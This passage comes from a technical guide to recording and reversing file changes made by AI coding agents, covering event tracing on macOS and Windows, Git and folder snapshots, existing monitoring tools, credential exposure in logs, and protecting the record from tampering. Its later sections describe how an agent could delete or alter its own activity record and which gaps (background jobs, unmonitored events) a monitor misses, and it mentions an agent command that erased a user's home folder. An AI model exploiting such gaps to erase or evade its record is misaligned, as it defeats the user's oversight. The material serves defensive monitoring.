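Discarding other programs' events shrinks the record the most. Cybereason's recording of the test malware held 1,758 events from 75 programs, and only 23 came from the malware's own program file. Eighteen of those 23 were just file opens. When the researchers recorded the installation of a small package for about a minute, they got 8,371 events. Dalton, in *Introducing*, recorded one small AppleScript test with `eslogger` and got about 1,791. None of these recordings involved a coding agent, but they show how many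 events a Mac generates even when a person runs a single small program.

### What Ana can undo

Suppose Ana wants to reverse the whole session. A list of events is enough to undo some changes but not others. This table compares the list with a Git commit she made just before the agent started.

| Change | From events alone | From the Git commit |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced `config.json` | No | Yes, if Git tracks the file |
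| Appended to `app.log` | Not reliably | Usually no, because many projects tell Git to ignore logs |
| Deleted `notes.txt` | No | Yes, if Ana had committed it |
| Created 200 dependency files | Yes, by deleting them | Usually no, because Git normally ignores this folder |
| Registered the job | Yes, by removing it | No, because it's outside the project |
| Created `report.txt` | Yes, by deleting it | Yes, because Git lists it as a new file |

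Ana can reverse 202 of the 205 entries from events alone. She can't reverse the other three this way, and they are the only entries that affected something she already had.

Reversing the rename doesn't bring back the old `config.json`, because the rename removed it. It only gives the new settings their temporary name again. For `notes.txt`, the deletion event includes the file's metadata, which covers its size and dates, according to Apple's *es_file_t*. Ana could learn that she had lost a 14 KB file she last edited on Thursday, but not what was in it. On Windows, Sysmon's archive of deleted files could hold a copy of `notes.txt`, but it could hold the old `config.json` only if Windows reports the replacement as a deletion.

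The log is a borderline case because appending leaves the earlier lines in place. If `app.log` was 50,000 bytes long and the script appended 2,048 bytes, cutting the file back to 50,000 bytes should restore it. ETW's write event includes a position, and the metadata in an ES write event should contain the old size. But this method assumes that nothing changed the earlier part of the file, for example through mapped memory. It would also remove any lines Ana's server has added since. Confirming that the restored log is correct requires a copy from before the session, or at least a hash of the old contents.

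### A copy for content, events for attribution

The simplest way to fill these gaps is to copy the project before the agent starts and record events while it runs. The copy preserves the original contents, and the events show which process changed them.

Git is the easiest way to make a copy, because most projects already use it. But it often ignores the files an agent changes outside the source code. *Monitor AI Tool Workspace Changes*, a guide on GitHub, lists newly installed packages, files created while programs run, and deleted files among the things Git doesn't show after an agent has finished. The guide is right about ignored files, but Git does show when a tracked file is missing.

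A full copy of the folder covers ignored files as well. On a Mac, `cp -Rc` clones the files, so the copy takes almost no extra space at first. Windows' standard file system can't clone files, so a copy takes as much space as the original. Leaving out dependency folders, which a package manager can download again, saves most of the space.

When the agent session ends, the recorder compares the project with the copy and matches each difference to the events for the same path:

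| Difference from the copy | Matching event | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A change with a known process |
| Yes | No | A gap in the events, or a change by a process outside the session |
| No | Yes | A temporary file, or a change that a process later reversed |

Neither half can replace the other. A comparison of two copies can't separate Ana's edits from the agent's. Weis, Welter and Apel describe the same problem in research on coding assistants, where the telemetry behind existing studies can't distinguish an agent's changes from inline completions or human edits.

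The copy also does not include any edits Ana made after creating it. If she made the copy at 10:00 and edited `notes.txt` until 10:10, and the agent deleted the file at 10:14, the copy lacks her last ten minutes of work. Making a new copy before each prompt reduces this loss.

Before the recorder restores the old `config.json`, it should check that the current file's hash matches the one from when the agent finished. If the hashes differ, Ana or another program has changed the file since, and restoring the old version would erase those changes.

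### Tools that already do part of this

AppLedger, a tool for Windows, comes closest to this pairing. It compares snapshots of chosen folders taken before and after a session. With elevated rights, it also uses ETW to record what happened in between. A developer can start a program through it with `record`, or use `attach` with a profile for AI coding tools to follow an agent that is already running.

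AppLedger identifies each process by its ID and creation time, and drops old IDs when Windows reuses them. It also does some of the reduction described above. If the snapshots show a new file and ETW shows a write to it, AppLedger reports one created file.

Without elevated rights, AppLedger has only the two snapshots. For Ana's session, they would show the altered `config.json` and `app.log`, the missing `notes.txt` and the 200 new files, but not which process made each change. `report.txt` would appear only if AppLedger took the second snapshot after the job had run.

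Aurora is a Windows security program that looks for attacks and doesn't produce change records, but it shows how much context a recorder can add to ETW events. Nextron Systems' *AURORA* (2025) describes how it attaches the command line and the chain of parent processes to events, and says that Sysmon doesn't provide this chain. A recorder can rebuild the chain from Sysmon's events, which link each process to its parent, but a single Aurora event is enough to show that `update.js` ran under the agent.

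Mac Monitor is a free graphical tool for exploring ES events. It comes as a finished app, so users don't have to apply for Apple's entitlement. They install it with Homebrew, a package manager, then approve its system extension and give the extension Full Disk Access. According to LADLABS's *Mac Monitor*, the tool links each event to the process that caused it, draws the process tree and exports the recording as JSON. Dalton, in *Introducing the Next Generation of Mac Monitor*, adds that version 2.0 can target one process tree and that users can choose from 47 event types.

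Mac Monitor's default list of event types at launch included `create` and `rename` but not `write`, `close` or `unlink`. With that list, a recording of Ana's session would show the new `config.json` and the 200 dependency files but miss the addition to `app.log` and the deletion of `notes.txt`. It helps to check the list before using Mac Monitor to record an agent. The tool is designed for investigating events by hand and doesn't reduce them to net changes.

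`eslogger` can produce the raw events for the same session with no extra software, but Ana would have to write her own script to reduce them. According to Apple's *eslogger(1)*, every event includes a `schema_version`, which the script should check.

IAXT, a menu-bar app for macOS, works without Apple's entitlement. It uses FSEvents and other sources open to ordinary programs, and labels each action "confirmed", "likely" or "possible" according to the strength of the evidence that a particular agent was responsible. The sample log in *Intelligent Agent eXecution Tracker* marks several file edits by Claude Code as "confirmed", a label that must rest on evidence other than FSEvents. The design puts easy installation ahead of catching every event, though Endpoint Security support is planned for later. The app records which files changed but not what changed in them, so *Intelligent Agent eXecution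 Tracker* recommends checking the contents with Git.

*flightrec 0.2.2* runs outside the agent, saves snapshots of files and shows the differences between them, so it could supply the file contents when an event recorder doesn't save them.

No released tool appears to use the descendants client yet, although the developer of Ouroboros has tested it. In *Is there some tutorial for the new es_new_descendants_client function?*, Kevin Elliott suggests starting from Apple's sample project *Monitoring System Events with Endpoint Security* and thinks a developer could adapt it fairly easily. macOS 27 is recent, so the wait for Apple to grant the entitlement may be one reason for the lack of tools.

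### Passwords and private work in the record

If each ES event takes 2 KB as JSON, the raw events from Ana's session take about 1.2 MB. The net record, at 200 bytes per entry, takes about 41 KB. Ana could keep the net records for years and delete the raw events after a few weeks. Deleting the raw events would also limit how much private information they expose.

Command lines are the most obvious risk. If an agent runs `curl -u ana:PASSWORD` to test a login page, the process event contains the real password. This happens often enough that *ACTUALIS*, a tool that reads the logs of Claude Code, Codex and other agents, lists credentials in shell commands first among its findings. A recorder that saves full command lines copies each password, possibly to a place that more people can read.

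Filters can remove secrets that follow common patterns, such as anything after `--password`, but they miss unusual ones. For most entries, the saved record needs only the program and the path of its script. For example, `node update.js` is enough to identify the process that changed `config.json`. The copy of the project needs the same care because it may contain keys in an `.env` file.

A system-wide recorder also logs Ana's own activity. Its events show when she started work, which programs she used and the names of files she opened or saved, perhaps including a job application or a medical letter. The recorder can avoid most of this by saving only events from the agent's process tree. To catch work that the agent hands to `launchd` or a scheduled task, it can also save events from jobs the session registered. A descendants client never receives events from Ana's own activity.

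Even a record limited to the agent can feel personal. Entire CLI saves agent sessions, including the prompts, where anyone with access to the project's repository can read them. Thoughtworks' *Entire CLI* reports that when the consultancy tried the tool with several teams, one team found the shared sessions useful, but some developers in others objected because they didn't want colleagues to see everything they had asked. File changes reveal less than prompts do, so a company could share the net changes and leave the prompts on the developer's machine.

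### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change Ana's files can also change a record stored among them. IAXT, for example, keeps its database in `~/Library/Logs/IAXT`, and according to its website, a user can delete the data with `rm -rf`. An agent could run the same command, either because of hidden instructions or by accident, as with the command that erased a user's whole home folder.

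A recorder that runs as root on a Mac can write to a folder that only root can open. The `eslogger` command shown earlier doesn't do this, even though it uses `sudo`. Ana's own shell creates `events.jsonl` before `sudo` starts, so the file belongs to her account. This version creates the file as root and puts a cloned copy of the project beside it:

```sh
sudo mkdir -p -m 700 /var/log/agent-changes
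sudo cp -Rc /Users/ana/shop /var/log/agent-changes/before
sudo sh -c 'eslogger fork exec exit create write close \
  truncate rename unlink clone \
  > /var/log/agent-changes/events.jsonl'
```

On Windows, ordinary users can usually change files in a new folder at the top of drive C, which includes the `C:\Traces` folder in the earlier ETW example. An administrator can limit a folder to administrators and the SYSTEM account:

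```bat
mkdir C:\AgentRecords
icacls C:\AgentRecords /inheritance:r ^
  /grant SYSTEM:(OI)(CI)F Administrators:(OI)(CI)F
```

An agent in an ordinary terminal then can't open the folder, even if Ana is an administrator.

A recorder with a descendants client is harder to protect, because it normally runs under Ana's account too. It could pass each entry to a small root service that only accepts new entries, but installing the service would require an administrator. It could also use AUTH events to deny the agent's processes access to the folder that holds the record. The background job in Ana's session could still delete the record, because it runs under her account and the client doesn't receive its events.

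Neither a protected folder nor a root service helps if the agent gets administrator rights, for example because Ana approves a `sudo` command without reading it. The record is safest on another machine, under an account that the laptop can use to add entries but not to change them. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a large system that sends records off the laptop. Cursor runs a 280-line script at each tool call, which writes the call to a local file, and Elastic's monitoring software sends it to a central database. Elastic has collected more than 13 million tool-call events from over 1,100 machines this way. These events record what the agent asked its tools to do rather than every file that changed, but a recorder could send its net entries the same way.

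The recorder should send each entry within seconds, because an agent can alter entries still waiting on the laptop. It should also number the entries so that the other machine can detect a missing one.
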